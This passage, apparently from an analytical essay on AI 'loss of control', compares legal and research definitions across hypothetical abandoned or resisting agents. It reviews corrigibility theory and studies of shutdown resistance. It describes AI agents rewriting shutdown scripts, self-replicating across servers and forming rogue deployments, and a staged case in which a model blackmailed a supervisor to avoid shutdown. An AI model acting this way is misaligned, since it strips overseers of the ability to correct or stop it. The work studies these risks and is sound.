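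Other industries sometimes do use "loss of control" for this kind of absence, as Stix and colleagues found when they compared sectors. In aviation, the term can cover a drone whose remote pilot is unable to command it, even if the drone is flying steadily along a programmed route. In the nuclear sector, it can cover the loss of a licensed radioactive source, which has no goals and need not have malfunctioned.

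In 1985, a radiotherapy clinic in the Brazilian city of Goiânia moved out of its building and left behind a machine containing radioactive caesium. Two years later, scavengers took the machine apart. Four people died, and the caesium contaminated about 250. This is the best precedent for treating the absence of users as a loss of control, but it applies only to things that are dangerous when left alone. A program that collects prices isn't dangerous in that way. An agent whose files contain the password to a company's bank account is closer to the caesium, because whoever finds the agent can use the password to do damage.

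### The wording of the reports and laws

Most definitions written specifically for AI require more than the absence of users. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 definition reserves the term for general-purpose AI that has ended up "outside of anyone's control", where getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition, which Barrett and colleagues quote, instead had "no clear path to regaining control". A company that has never heard of the forgotten agent arguably has no clear path to regaining control, even though regaining it would be quick and easy. The agent could therefore meet the 2025 wording but not the 2026 wording.

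Bengio and colleagues name three factors required for active loss of control, in which an AI system itself undermines human control. The system needs the capabilities to do so, a propensity to use them in harmful ways, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity. They set aside passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too much.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers of such models comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Barrett and colleagues, it describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The description is meant to identify a category of risk that companies must assess, so using it to classify single incidents goes somewhat beyond its purpose.

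In a 2025 report on emergency preparedness for RAND, an American research organization, Somani and colleagues define loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" (quoted in Stix and colleagues). The failure must also have unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a much broader approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill they introduced in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios, among other incidents. They list seven kinds of behavior, any one of which would qualify:

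- acting contrary to instructions or programming
- deviating from rules that designers or operators have set
- altering operational rules or safety constraints without authorization
- operating beyond the scope that designers or operators intended
- pursuing goals different from the intended ones
- subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity"

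The words about harm to humanity most naturally apply only to the last item. On that reading, a chatbot that ignores an instruction to answer in French would meet the definition.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as an AI system departing from authorized constraints so far that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse undesired and unintended outcomes.

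California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report critical safety incidents. These include loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury", though the law doesn't define loss of control. Developers must also report a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

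New York's legislators came closest to making the absence of a user part of the test. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 counted a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident, but only if the event also provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. California's list of incidents has no equivalent of the clause about users, so it is uncertain whether the clause survives in the law that takes effect in January 2027.

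The table applies each definition to the four cases described in the first section. It assumes that every system uses a model large enough for the two state laws to cover it, that the trading agent runs on one rented server, and that the operator of the resisting agent can still cut the power.

| Definition | Idle server | Forgotten agent | Self-funding agent | Resisting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
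| Bengio and colleagues | No | No | No, while the host can stop it cheaply | No, while the operator can cut the power |
| EU Code of Practice | No | No | Yes, if losing one of the three abilities is enough | Yes, if losing one of the three abilities is enough |
| RAND | No | No | Only if the results could be catastrophic | Only if the results could be catastrophic |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
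| Institute for Security and Technology | No | No | No | Only if the operator cannot reverse the outcome |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No, without death or injury | No, without death or injury |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | No | No | Only with evidence of greater risk of critical harm | Only with evidence of greater risk of critical harm |

### Why the answers differ

No definition of loss of control covers the idle server. It computes nothing, and an administrator has the password. If the absence of users were enough for a loss of control, the idle server would be the purest example, so its exclusion from every definition is strong evidence that these writers mean something other than the absence of users.

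Only the senators' bill might count the forgotten agent as a loss of control, because it includes an item about intended scope. The manager intended the report for her team, so sending it to nobody is arguably outside that scope. But one could equally say that the agent is doing exactly what she asked, since she requested a report every morning and set no end date. The bill's wording doesn't settle which reading is right. The other definitions exclude the agent for separate reasons: the company could easily stop it, it hasn't violated any constraint, and it has hurt nobody.

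The disagreement over the trading agent is partly about which ability matters. In the EU definition, "losing the ability to direct, modify, or shut down" can mean losing all three abilities or any one of them. Nobody can direct the trading agent or change its instructions, but the hosting company can shut it down, so it meets the definition only if losing one ability is enough. The Code also concerns a model, and the agent may rent its model from a laboratory that can still modify or withdraw it. In that case, people have lost the ability to direct the agent but still have full control of the model it runs on.

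The definitions also differ on whose control counts. Bengio and colleagues write "anyone's", which includes a hosting company that doesn't know the agent exists. The Institute for Security and Technology refers to the human operator, and the trading agent's operator is dead, so she can't reverse anything. The agent still falls outside the institute's definition, because it has kept to the constraints she authorized. For the senators, the doubt is again about scope, which depends on whether she meant the agent to trade after her death.

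The answer under the 2026 definition could change if the agent spread to many hosts, as at the third level of Qu and colleagues' scale. Stopping it might then become extremely costly, even if all it did was trade. The case would meet the opening definition but would not fit the three factors well, since the agent has shown no propensity to undermine anyone's control. Bengio and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that a person might design a system to undermine human control. That would describe an owner who built her agent to survive every attempt to close it down, but not an owner who only wanted reliable hosting.

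The resisting agent is the only case with a plain "yes" in its column. It has altered an operating rule without permission and disabled a shutdown mechanism, and both are on the senators' list. Under other definitions, the answer depends on what happens next. If the operator notices and unplugs the machine, regaining control takes a few minutes, and Bengio and colleagues would not count the episode. The EU wording includes "reliably", and a shutdown command that silently does nothing is unreliable even if the operator can unplug the machine. But the operator can still direct the agent in other ways, so the answer again depends on whether losing one of the three abilities is enough or all three must be lost.

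California's law excludes the episode because nobody was hurt. Its separate provision on deception might apply if the agent had hidden what it did from the company that developed the model. In the example, the agent edited a script belonging to its operator, which may be a different company. Under New York's June wording, rewriting the script was behavior that no user requested, but the incident would also have to provide evidence that critical harm had become more likely.

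New York's second requirement was evidence of danger, which the absence of a user request doesn't provide. Without that requirement, the clause about users might have covered every agent that runs on a timer, unless the user's original setup counted as a continuing request. Millions of harmless scheduled runs could then have become safety incidents.

### How serious each case is

Stix and colleagues sort scenarios by how severe they are and how difficult their harm is to interrupt, then divide them into three degrees, whose boundaries they say are not exact. A yes-or-no definition would put a disabled shutdown script in the same category as the end of humanity. Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. They set its upper limit at the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use to identify national-level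 events. Bounded loss of control covers great damage or suffering that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control covers maximally severe and permanent outcomes, such as human extinction.

By this measure the idle server doesn't rank even as a deviation, because it does little harm beyond wasting electricity. The forgotten agent is a deviation at most, since it wastes some money and has a login that a thief could use. The trading agent is probably a deviation too, unless it becomes large enough to disturb a market. The resisting agent's classification depends almost entirely on its job. Disabling a shutdown script is a nuisance if the agent sorts holiday photographs, but it could be the start of a bounded loss of control if the agent runs part of a power grid.

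The grid therefore measures the severity of consequences, which is different from what the definitions describe. The resisting agent comes closest to meeting most of the definitions, but on the facts given it does no more harm than the forgotten agent. We can still learn a great deal about a system when the consequences it causes are small.

The chart is also a poor guide to systems whose only remarkable feature is that nobody can switch them off. If the trading agent had copied itself to a hundred hosts and traded tiny sums, it would be very hard to stop but nearly harmless. It would score low on both axes, because both rest on the same estimate of economic damage.

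The presence of users can also make little difference to how severe an incident is. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes one at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Someone had just given that agent the task and wanted the result, yet it did more damage in a day than the forgotten agent is likely to do in years.

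### Early warnings and false alarms

The case for a wide definition is that a narrow one applies too late. If an event counts as a loss of control only once regaining control is extremely difficult, the easier remedies are gone by the time anyone can use the label. Bollinger and colleagues argue that operators can lose control gradually. As agents prove useful, operators check their output less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to give away. This could easily have happened with the forgotten agent, whose team might have skimmed its reports for a year before the first member left. On this view, the loss of control starts while an agent still has many users, and having no users is its last stage.

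Researchers can also count more incidents if they use a wide definition. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 transcripts of people's conversations with chatbots from public posts. Bollinger and colleagues report that the think tank found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the system's operators don't share, between October 2025 and March 2026. The last month had 4.9 times as many incidents as the first. Some of that increase may reflect more people using agents and posting what they did, but researchers can investigate the trend. Bollinger and colleagues also say that nobody has confirmed a real-world incident of the kind their own detection methods are meant to find, so the count of confirmed incidents of that kind for the same half-year is zero.

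Stix and colleagues worry that people who announce a loss of control whenever an AI system disappoints them will be "crying wolf", and that policymakers may come to regard the whole subject as remote speculation. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed an expert who called the term "poorly defined to date". They point out that it can technically cover both a chatbot that evades one of its restrictions and a superintelligent agent that acquires resources around the world, although the two need very different responses.

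For systems without users, this is the more persuasive worry. A large company may have thousands of forgotten scripts and accounts. If each one counted as a loss of control, the security team would get an alarm for every abandoned backup job and soon stop reading the alarms. The label would also suggest the wrong remedy. To deal with forgotten agents, the company needs a list of what it runs, with a named owner and an expiry date for each item. If an agent rewrites its shutdown script, the company needs to investigate why, and an expiry date won't help if the agent can edit that too.

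An obvious compromise is to grade the warnings, and the Institute for Security and Technology proposes levels from 0 to 5. At level 0, there are no indicators of loss of control, and at level 1, researchers have seen them only in controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, level 3 a consistent pattern across deployments, and level 4 widespread incidents with measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures don't work. The levels describe the overall state of the evidence, but they give a rough idea of where single cases belong. If the resisting agent were a real deployment, it would be an isolated incident at level 2, because avoiding shutdown is one of the institute's seven indicators.

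The forgotten agent would be at level 0. It faithfully sends a report to nobody, and displays none of the seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behavior, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in a model's behavior. Even a scale designed for early warnings can miss a system that everyone has abandoned, because its designers looked for changes in what the AI does, and in this case only what people do has changed. Bollinger and colleagues suggest using other evidence, including procurement records and budget allocations, to see how institutions drift into depending on AI. Those records would serve better here too, because they would show that somebody is still paying for the morning price report.

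## The difference between running on and resisting being stopped

A company can discover a forgotten agent through an unexplained charge, but the charge doesn't show how the agent will respond when someone tries to switch it off. Most agents would stop, but one that rewrites shutdown scripts could have produced the same charge every month for years. To tell the two apart, someone has to try to stop the agent or have good grounds for predicting how it would respond.

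### What happens when someone tries

A system resists being stopped if its own behavior would make an attempt to stop it less likely to succeed than an attempt to stop an inert program in the same place. Suppose an administrator could shut down the inert program 95 times out of 100, failing the other times because he mistypes a name or lacks a password. If he would also succeed 95 times with an agent, the agent doesn't resist. If he would succeed only 40 times, the agent's behavior accounts for the 55 additional failures. Nobody could measure this so exactly, but the comparison separates the effect of the agent's behavior from the effect of where it runs.

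A system might still be running for one of three reasons: nobody has tried to stop it, its infrastructure gives people no way to switch it off, or it works against attempts to stop it. Nobody has tried to stop the idle server, the forgotten agent or the dead woman's trading agent. Only the resisting agent has worked against its operator, whose shutdown script it rewrote.

A clean record is weak evidence that an agent would accept being stopped if nobody has ever tried to stop it. The company could test this by stopping the agent on an ordinary working day, checking that it has stopped, and starting it again. Laboratory tests are less informative, because some models behave differently when they detect a test. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models are starting to do this reliably in some experiments. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose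 AI*, however, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judge the evidence that models have such awareness of their own situation to be slightly negative, partly because a model may only be repeating what it memorized about itself in training.

People also disagree about which reactions count as resistance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a guide for scoring what a model writes when told it will be shut down. Under the guide, a model resists if it pleads, bargains, stalls, asks for a backup copy of itself or urges the user to object on its behalf. Farewells and sentimental remarks don't count, but a real attempt to delay counts even if it is polite. This is stricter than the comparison with an inert program, because a model that asks for a backup and is switched off a second later has resisted under the guide, even though it hasn't made the operator any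 less likely to succeed. An objection can be useful, such as a warning that the agent is halfway through moving a customer's files. But a false warning lowers the chance of a successful shutdown if the operator believes it.

### When there is no switch

The Tornado Cash contracts on Ethereum keep running because nobody has the power to switch them off, and they do nothing to resist being stopped. Conficker, a Windows worm, was hard to remove partly because its makers programmed it to block infected machines from reaching the websites of antivirus companies. Conficker shows that a program can resist removal without wanting anything.

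It is harder to tell whether a system is resisting shutdown when it has helped to build the infrastructure that protects it. Suppose the trading agent now runs on a hundred rented servers. If its owner rented them before she died, the agent isn't resisting, because a hundred copies of an inert program would be just as hard to remove. If the agent rented them, the answer depends on which inert program it is compared with. The agent is no harder to shut down than an inert program on the same hundred servers, but far harder than one on the single server where it began.

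Starting from the single server seems right, since an agent can resist by preparing in advance. But it also counts much innocent engineering as resistance. Companies run copies of a website in several cities so that a fire in one won't take the site offline, and those copies also make the site slower to shut down. Many servers run a supervisor program that restarts any process that stops. An administrator who kills an agent's process and sees it return three seconds later might suspect resistance, but the supervisor can't distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop. If he uses the supervisor's own stop command, both programs end. A fair attempt to stop a system therefore has to use the controls its operators provided.

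It helps to know whether one command still stops every copy of the agent on a hundred servers, and what the agent does differently when people start closing its accounts. An agent that replaces lost servers at the same rate, whatever the cause of the loss, may only be maintaining its capacity. But if it reads a hosting company's closure notice and moves to hosts known to ignore complaints, the simplest explanation is that it is avoiding the closure.

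The distinction can matter less for risk assessment. Bengio and colleagues count both kinds of difficulty as persistence, which they define as the ability to continue operating despite attempts at shutdown. Their examples include copying to new hardware and attacks that deter people from regaining control. Either would make a system hard to contain, so someone planning for emergencies has reason to worry about both. But how hard a system is to contain doesn't show whether it opposes the people trying to contain it.

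### Active or passive, adversarial or accidental

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly distinguishes active loss of control, where the system itself undermines control, from passive loss of control. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or stop overseeing systems because they trust them. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

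The forgotten agent only partly fits the description of passive loss of control. People stopped overseeing it, and it did nothing to bring that about. But they stopped because they left for other jobs, not because they trusted it too much, and its decisions aren't important. It would fit better if the company's shops still set their prices from its reports without anyone checking them, because it would then have users, and the danger would come from their reliance on it.

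People can also cause the active kind deliberately. The 2025 report mentions protecting a system's operation from interference as one motive. One person with a sufficiently capable system could tell it to resist interference and ignore all later requests, including her own. An agent with such instructions would belong in the active category from launch, even if nobody had yet tried to stop it.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, keeps the division between active and passive loss of control. It adds that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents. Its examples are Conway, a project for agents that cover their own costs, and Moltbook, a social network for agents. It reports credible fears that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive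 species in cyberspace". This comparison fits the trading agent better than either "active" or "passive" does, because an invasive species doesn't resist anyone in particular. Someone releases it, it finds a place where it can live, and it becomes harder to remove as it spreads.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides cases by the response they need. In adversarial loss of control, an advanced AI system intentionally tries to undermine human control. Accidental loss of control has structural causes, such as people depending on AI for so long that they can no longer manage without it, or many agents interacting faster than anyone can intervene. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers like those that halt a stock exchange when prices collapse. They act automatically, and people can reset them quickly because the danger ends once the systems are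 disconnected from each other. An adversarial system adapts, so people need to escalate step by step and keep each restriction in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

He also has names for milder cases. "Sub-LOC" covers systems with degraded oversight where people still have a straightforward way to regain full control. A "nuisance rogue" behaves adversarially and could do significant harm, but lacks the capability or access to be seriously hard to contain.

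| Case | Why it is still running | Active or passive | Gruetzemacher's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle server | Nobody has tried to stop it | Neither | No category needed |
| Forgotten agent | Nobody has tried to stop it | Passive at most | Sub-LOC |
| Self-funding agent on one server | Nobody has tried to stop it | Neither, unless its owner told it to resist | Sub-LOC |
| Self-funding agent on a hundred servers it rented | Removal is slow and expensive | Disputable | Disputable |
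| Resisting agent | It works against the attempt | Active behavior | Nuisance rogue, if it could do serious harm |

The trading agent on a hundred servers is a disputable case because Gruetzemacher's adversarial category requires intention. The category includes large populations of modestly capable agents that copy themselves and adapt to avoid removal. An agent that spread only for reliability would look much the same to the people trying to remove it. They would be wise to treat it as an adversary at first, because resetting a circuit breaker too early would let an adversary start again. The forgotten agent doesn't need that much caution, because the IT department can revoke its login.

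### What accepting correction requires

An agent that doesn't resist being stopped may still fall short of what safety researchers want. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls agents that accept correction "corrigible" and sets out four conditions, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it as the system changes.

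The forgotten agent meets the conditions about tolerance and deception without doing anything, but it fails the other two. When the manager's email address stopped working, a corrigible agent would have treated this as a broken safety measure and asked the IT department who was now responsible for it. So an abandoned system can be harmless and unresisting without being corrigible.

Soares and colleagues also tried to build a corrigible agent mathematically, and their difficulties are relevant to systems that nobody is watching. They considered an agent that scores outcomes by one function, U_N, in normal operation and by another, U_S, after someone presses a shutdown button. If the agent expects a higher score from normal operation, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it expects a higher score from shutdown, it has a reason to get the button pressed. One proposed remedy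 adds a correction to the shutdown score:

correction = E[U_N, if nobody presses] − E[U_S, if somebody presses]

E means the expected value, given what the agent has done so far. With the correction, the agent expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing by influencing the button. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working, and Soares and colleagues concluded that this indifference was not enough for corrigibility. The weakness would matter a great deal in an agent that runs for years without supervision. Software updates break shutdown scripts and security certificates expire, and an indifferent agent would do nothing to repair its off switch, even though it would never interfere with it.

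Elliott Thornley's version of the problem, from *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), is less demanding. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that these requirements conflict under six assumptions, most of them standard in theories of rational choice. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing.

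For example, suppose the agent values continued running at 10 and shutdown at 0. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 30% chance that somebody will press it, so the agent's expected value is 7. If it interferes, the chance falls to 10% and the expected value rises to 9. The agent would prefer to keep running if it had a goal that it could achieve better by running longer.

By this calculation, an abandoned agent has less reason to disable its off switch than a closely supervised one. If nobody is around, the chance that someone will press the button might be 0.1%. Removing that chance entirely would gain the agent only 0.01, and even a small penalty for interfering would outweigh that. The incentive to interfere returns as soon as somebody notices the agent and starts asking about it.

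Thorstad, a philosopher, disputes how much Thornley's theorem shows about real danger. He compares an agent to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog's preference without a command doesn't predict what it will do once it hears one. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an agent new information, because people don't usually make such requests without a reason. Carrying on would also now mean disobeying someone. An agent that cares about human preferences might therefore prefer running to stopping but still stop on request. Such an agent violates Thornley's assumption that it is indifferent to whether it tampered with the shutdown button, as long as the results are the same.

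Thorstad's reply works well when somebody asks the agent to stop. It is less reassuring for an agent that runs alone, because the dog drops its find only when its owner is there to tell it to. An unsupervised agent can change its servers, passwords and scripts long before anyone asks it to stop, and Thornley's original setting, in which nobody has yet made a request, fits that period better. Thorstad's reply also depends on the agent caring what people want. He thinks those who fear catastrophe need to argue that it won't care, and that an agent can fail to do everything people want while being far from indifferent to them.

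Thornley and his collaborators have a different remedy. They train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that an agent wants to do well in whatever time it has but doesn't care how long that is. Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, tested this with simple agents that collected coins on a grid. They measured an agent's neutrality by how evenly it spread its chances across the possible lengths of the game:

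Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

With two possible lengths, an agent that reaches each half the time scores 1, the maximum, and an agent that always chooses the longer game scores 0. The trained agents came close to the maximum and still collected nearly as many coins as possible for the length of each game. But an agent that has no preference about how long it runs gives up whatever it could have gained from more time. Thorstad calls this a safety tax and points out that it has no upper limit. If a longer game offered a thousand more coins, a neutral agent would still take the shorter one half the time. This might frustrate the owner of an assistant that is supposed to finish long jobs. It could be useful in an agent that might outlive its owner, since a neutral trading agent would be as likely to let its server contract lapse as to renew it.

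### An overseer who may not be there

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) instead describes an agent with no special rule about shutdown. Its goal is to do what its human overseer wants, but it isn't sure what that is, so it has a reason to let her decide. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the overseer to allow it or switch the agent off.

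Suppose the agent believes that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the overseer and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the overseer allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent does better by leaving the overseer in control of the off switch because it is uncertain what the action is worth. If it were sure that the action was worth +10, it would gain nothing by waiting.

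The result depends on how often the overseer is wrong. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which falls to 2 when she is wrong 40% of the time. If she is wrong more often than that, the agent does better by acting without her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the overseer is present. The following extension is not theirs. Suppose the overseer is absent with probability q, and an agent that gets no answer does nothing. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − q), and acting at once is still worth 2. If the agent believes q is greater than 2/3, it does better by acting without permission.

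An agent like this could therefore defer to its overseer at first and later stop deferring, with no change to its goals. Each unanswered message would give it more reason to think that nobody was reading. An engineer who tested it in its first month, when its manager replied promptly, would see it always ask permission, but three years after the manager left, it might act without asking.

The 2/3 figure depends on the numbers chosen, and other numbers can change the conclusion. If the bad outcome were −15, acting at once would be worth zero on average, and waiting would be at least as good no matter how unlikely an answer was. At −100, acting at once would be clearly worse than waiting. So the overseer's absence gives the agent a reason to act only if the action looks worthwhile on average without her. An agent that underestimates the harm it could do will misjudge this, and nobody will be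 there to correct it.

The extension also assumes that the agent must either act immediately or wait forever. If waiting doesn't reduce the payoff, the agent can do better by asking, waiting long enough to be sure whether anyone is there, and acting if nobody replies. That plan is worth 6(1 − q) + 2q, or 6 − 4q. It is better than acting at once unless the overseer is certainly absent, and better than waiting forever unless she is certainly present.

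Under this plan, silence also eventually counts as permission. A designer who wants silence to mean refusal has to build that in as a rule, because an agent that maximizes expected value won't choose it for an action like this one. The rule keeps the agent from doing anything that nobody approved, but it lowers expected value by 2q. If the overseer is almost certainly gone, that loss is nearly 2, the whole value of acting.

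### What a model should do when its principal is gone

Anthropic has chosen something close to that rule for extreme cases. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, a document describing how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. Under it, Claude should give different degrees of trust to Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users, which Anthropic calls the principal hierarchy. If Claude has strong evidence that this hierarchy has been compromised, for example because someone has stolen its weights, it should withdraw its help and become safely passive. Even then, it shouldn't deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude's judgments about its principals to license such behavior.

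An abandoned agent is in a different position from a stolen one. When the trading agent's owner died, nobody improperly took her place, and if the agent uses a Claude model, Anthropic is still at the top of the hierarchy. The constitution's guidance on long autonomous tasks is more relevant to the forgotten agent. If Claude notices that no human is aware that a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close, or at least seek human attention before going on. That would be enough for the morning price report, where the agent could write to the IT department and stop after a month of bounced emails.

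Stopping is a poor default where people depend on the work. If an agent manages the heating in an apartment building and its owner dies in January, the tenants will want it to carry on until somebody takes over. Stopping by default also makes an agent easy to disable, since anyone who can persuade it that its principals are gone can switch it off. Neither problem justifies resisting being stopped, because an agent can keep the heating on, tell every tenant that it needs a new supervisor, and still stop at once when someone with authority tells it to.

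Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024) that corrigibility should be an agent's only goal, because an agent with other goals would sometimes have a reason to sacrifice corrigibility for them. He describes a corrigible agent as one that treats itself as a possibly flawed tool and focuses on giving its principal the power to fix its flaws and mistakes.

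A dead principal can't fix anything, so the central task in this description becomes impossible. The description's caution suggests that the agent should wind down and remain easy to correct. But after its principal's death, an agent devoted only to her might regard everyone else as an outsider and refuse instructions from her executor, who would have the best claim to give them. The obvious solution is for the owner to name a successor while she is alive, as Hu and Fangting's imaginary inheritance standard requires. Without a named successor, the agent has to judge for itself who its new principal is, and corrigibility was meant to spare people from relying on that kind of judgment.

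### What models have done when told they would be shut down

The best-known measurements come from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, who gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

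Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they told the models to shut down even if this interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. When they added that this instruction took priority over every other, it resisted 2% of the time.

The dispute is about why the models did this. Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, because the researchers had asked the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the models were told that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A drive for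 self-preservation should have made them resist more, so the result fits confusion about conflicting instructions better.

A model that defeats a shutdown because it misread its instructions has still made the shutdown less likely to succeed than it would be with an inert program, whatever the model was trying to do. The clearer instructions also assume that somebody is there to write them. An administrator who finds an unknown process won't write a careful explanation of why it has to stop, but he won't normally ask for its cooperation either. Unlike the models in the experiment, an agent usually can't affect its own shutdown once he has revoked its login.

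In another experiment, which leaves less room for confusion, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email, where it could learn that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The situation was staged and left the model very few options, so the result doesn't show how often anything similar would happen in ordinary use.

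Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He denies that this shows they would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues gave the models a single harmless task, and clear instructions removed nearly all the resistance in every model except Grok 4. These are fair objections to a claim about human extinction, but weak ones to the more modest claim that a company should check whether its agents stop when told to.

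Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of self-preservation. No study rated highly for how well its findings would carry over from the laboratory to real use. The studies covered models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review can't rule out stronger tendencies in the much more capable models released since. Uuk and colleagues add that better evidence about the most dangerous behavior may be impossible to get, because nobody could responsibly create the conditions for that behavior.

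In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected that agents would be able to make such deployments substantially more robust within months.

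This was a judgment about what could happen, and METR did not claim to have found a rogue deployment at any of the companies. METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from the arrangement without the public learning of it, and that all of them could redact their private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor important to its main conclusions.

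The forgotten agent comes close to meeting METR's definition. It runs autonomously and nobody now at the company knows about it, but it has permission, because a manager with the authority to set it up did so. An investigator who found either kind of agent would see an unfamiliar process using a valid login and would need to find out who created it. That is harder when companies delete managers' records after they leave.

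## When running on becomes the pursuit of a dangerous goal

### Two meanings of "purposeless"

The forgotten agent still has a goal, even though nobody benefits any longer from its price report, which goes to an empty mailing list. Every morning it has a report to finish, and it chooses each step by whether the step will help. If a competitor has moved its prices to a new web page, the agent looks for the page. An administrator who finds the agent may well call it purposeless, which is true if the word means that the agent no longer benefits anyone, but false if it means that the agent has no goal. A lawn sprinkler on a timer, by contrast, benefits the gardener but has no goal.

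In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) represents an agent's goals by a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. A system that gives every outcome the same number has, in effect, no goals, and Tarsney doesn't count it as a genuine agent. It has no reason to keep itself running, because it gives the same number to outcomes where it is on and outcomes where it is off. The idle server doesn't compute or prefer anything, so it is purposeless in both senses.

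When a system's users leave, the benefit of running it ends, but any goal it had stays the same. Their departure doesn't create a dangerous goal, though it does remove people who might have noticed one. Users don't appear in the best-known argument that harmless goals can lead to dangerous behavior.

### From playing chess to staying switched on

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even AI systems with harmless goals would do harm unless people designed them carefully. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A robot that has been switched off plays no chess, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) adds that the robot would try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew had no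 trouble following the logic.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. He argues that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones. Applied to a system that keeps running, the argument has four steps:

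1. The agent has a goal that depends on what happens in the future.
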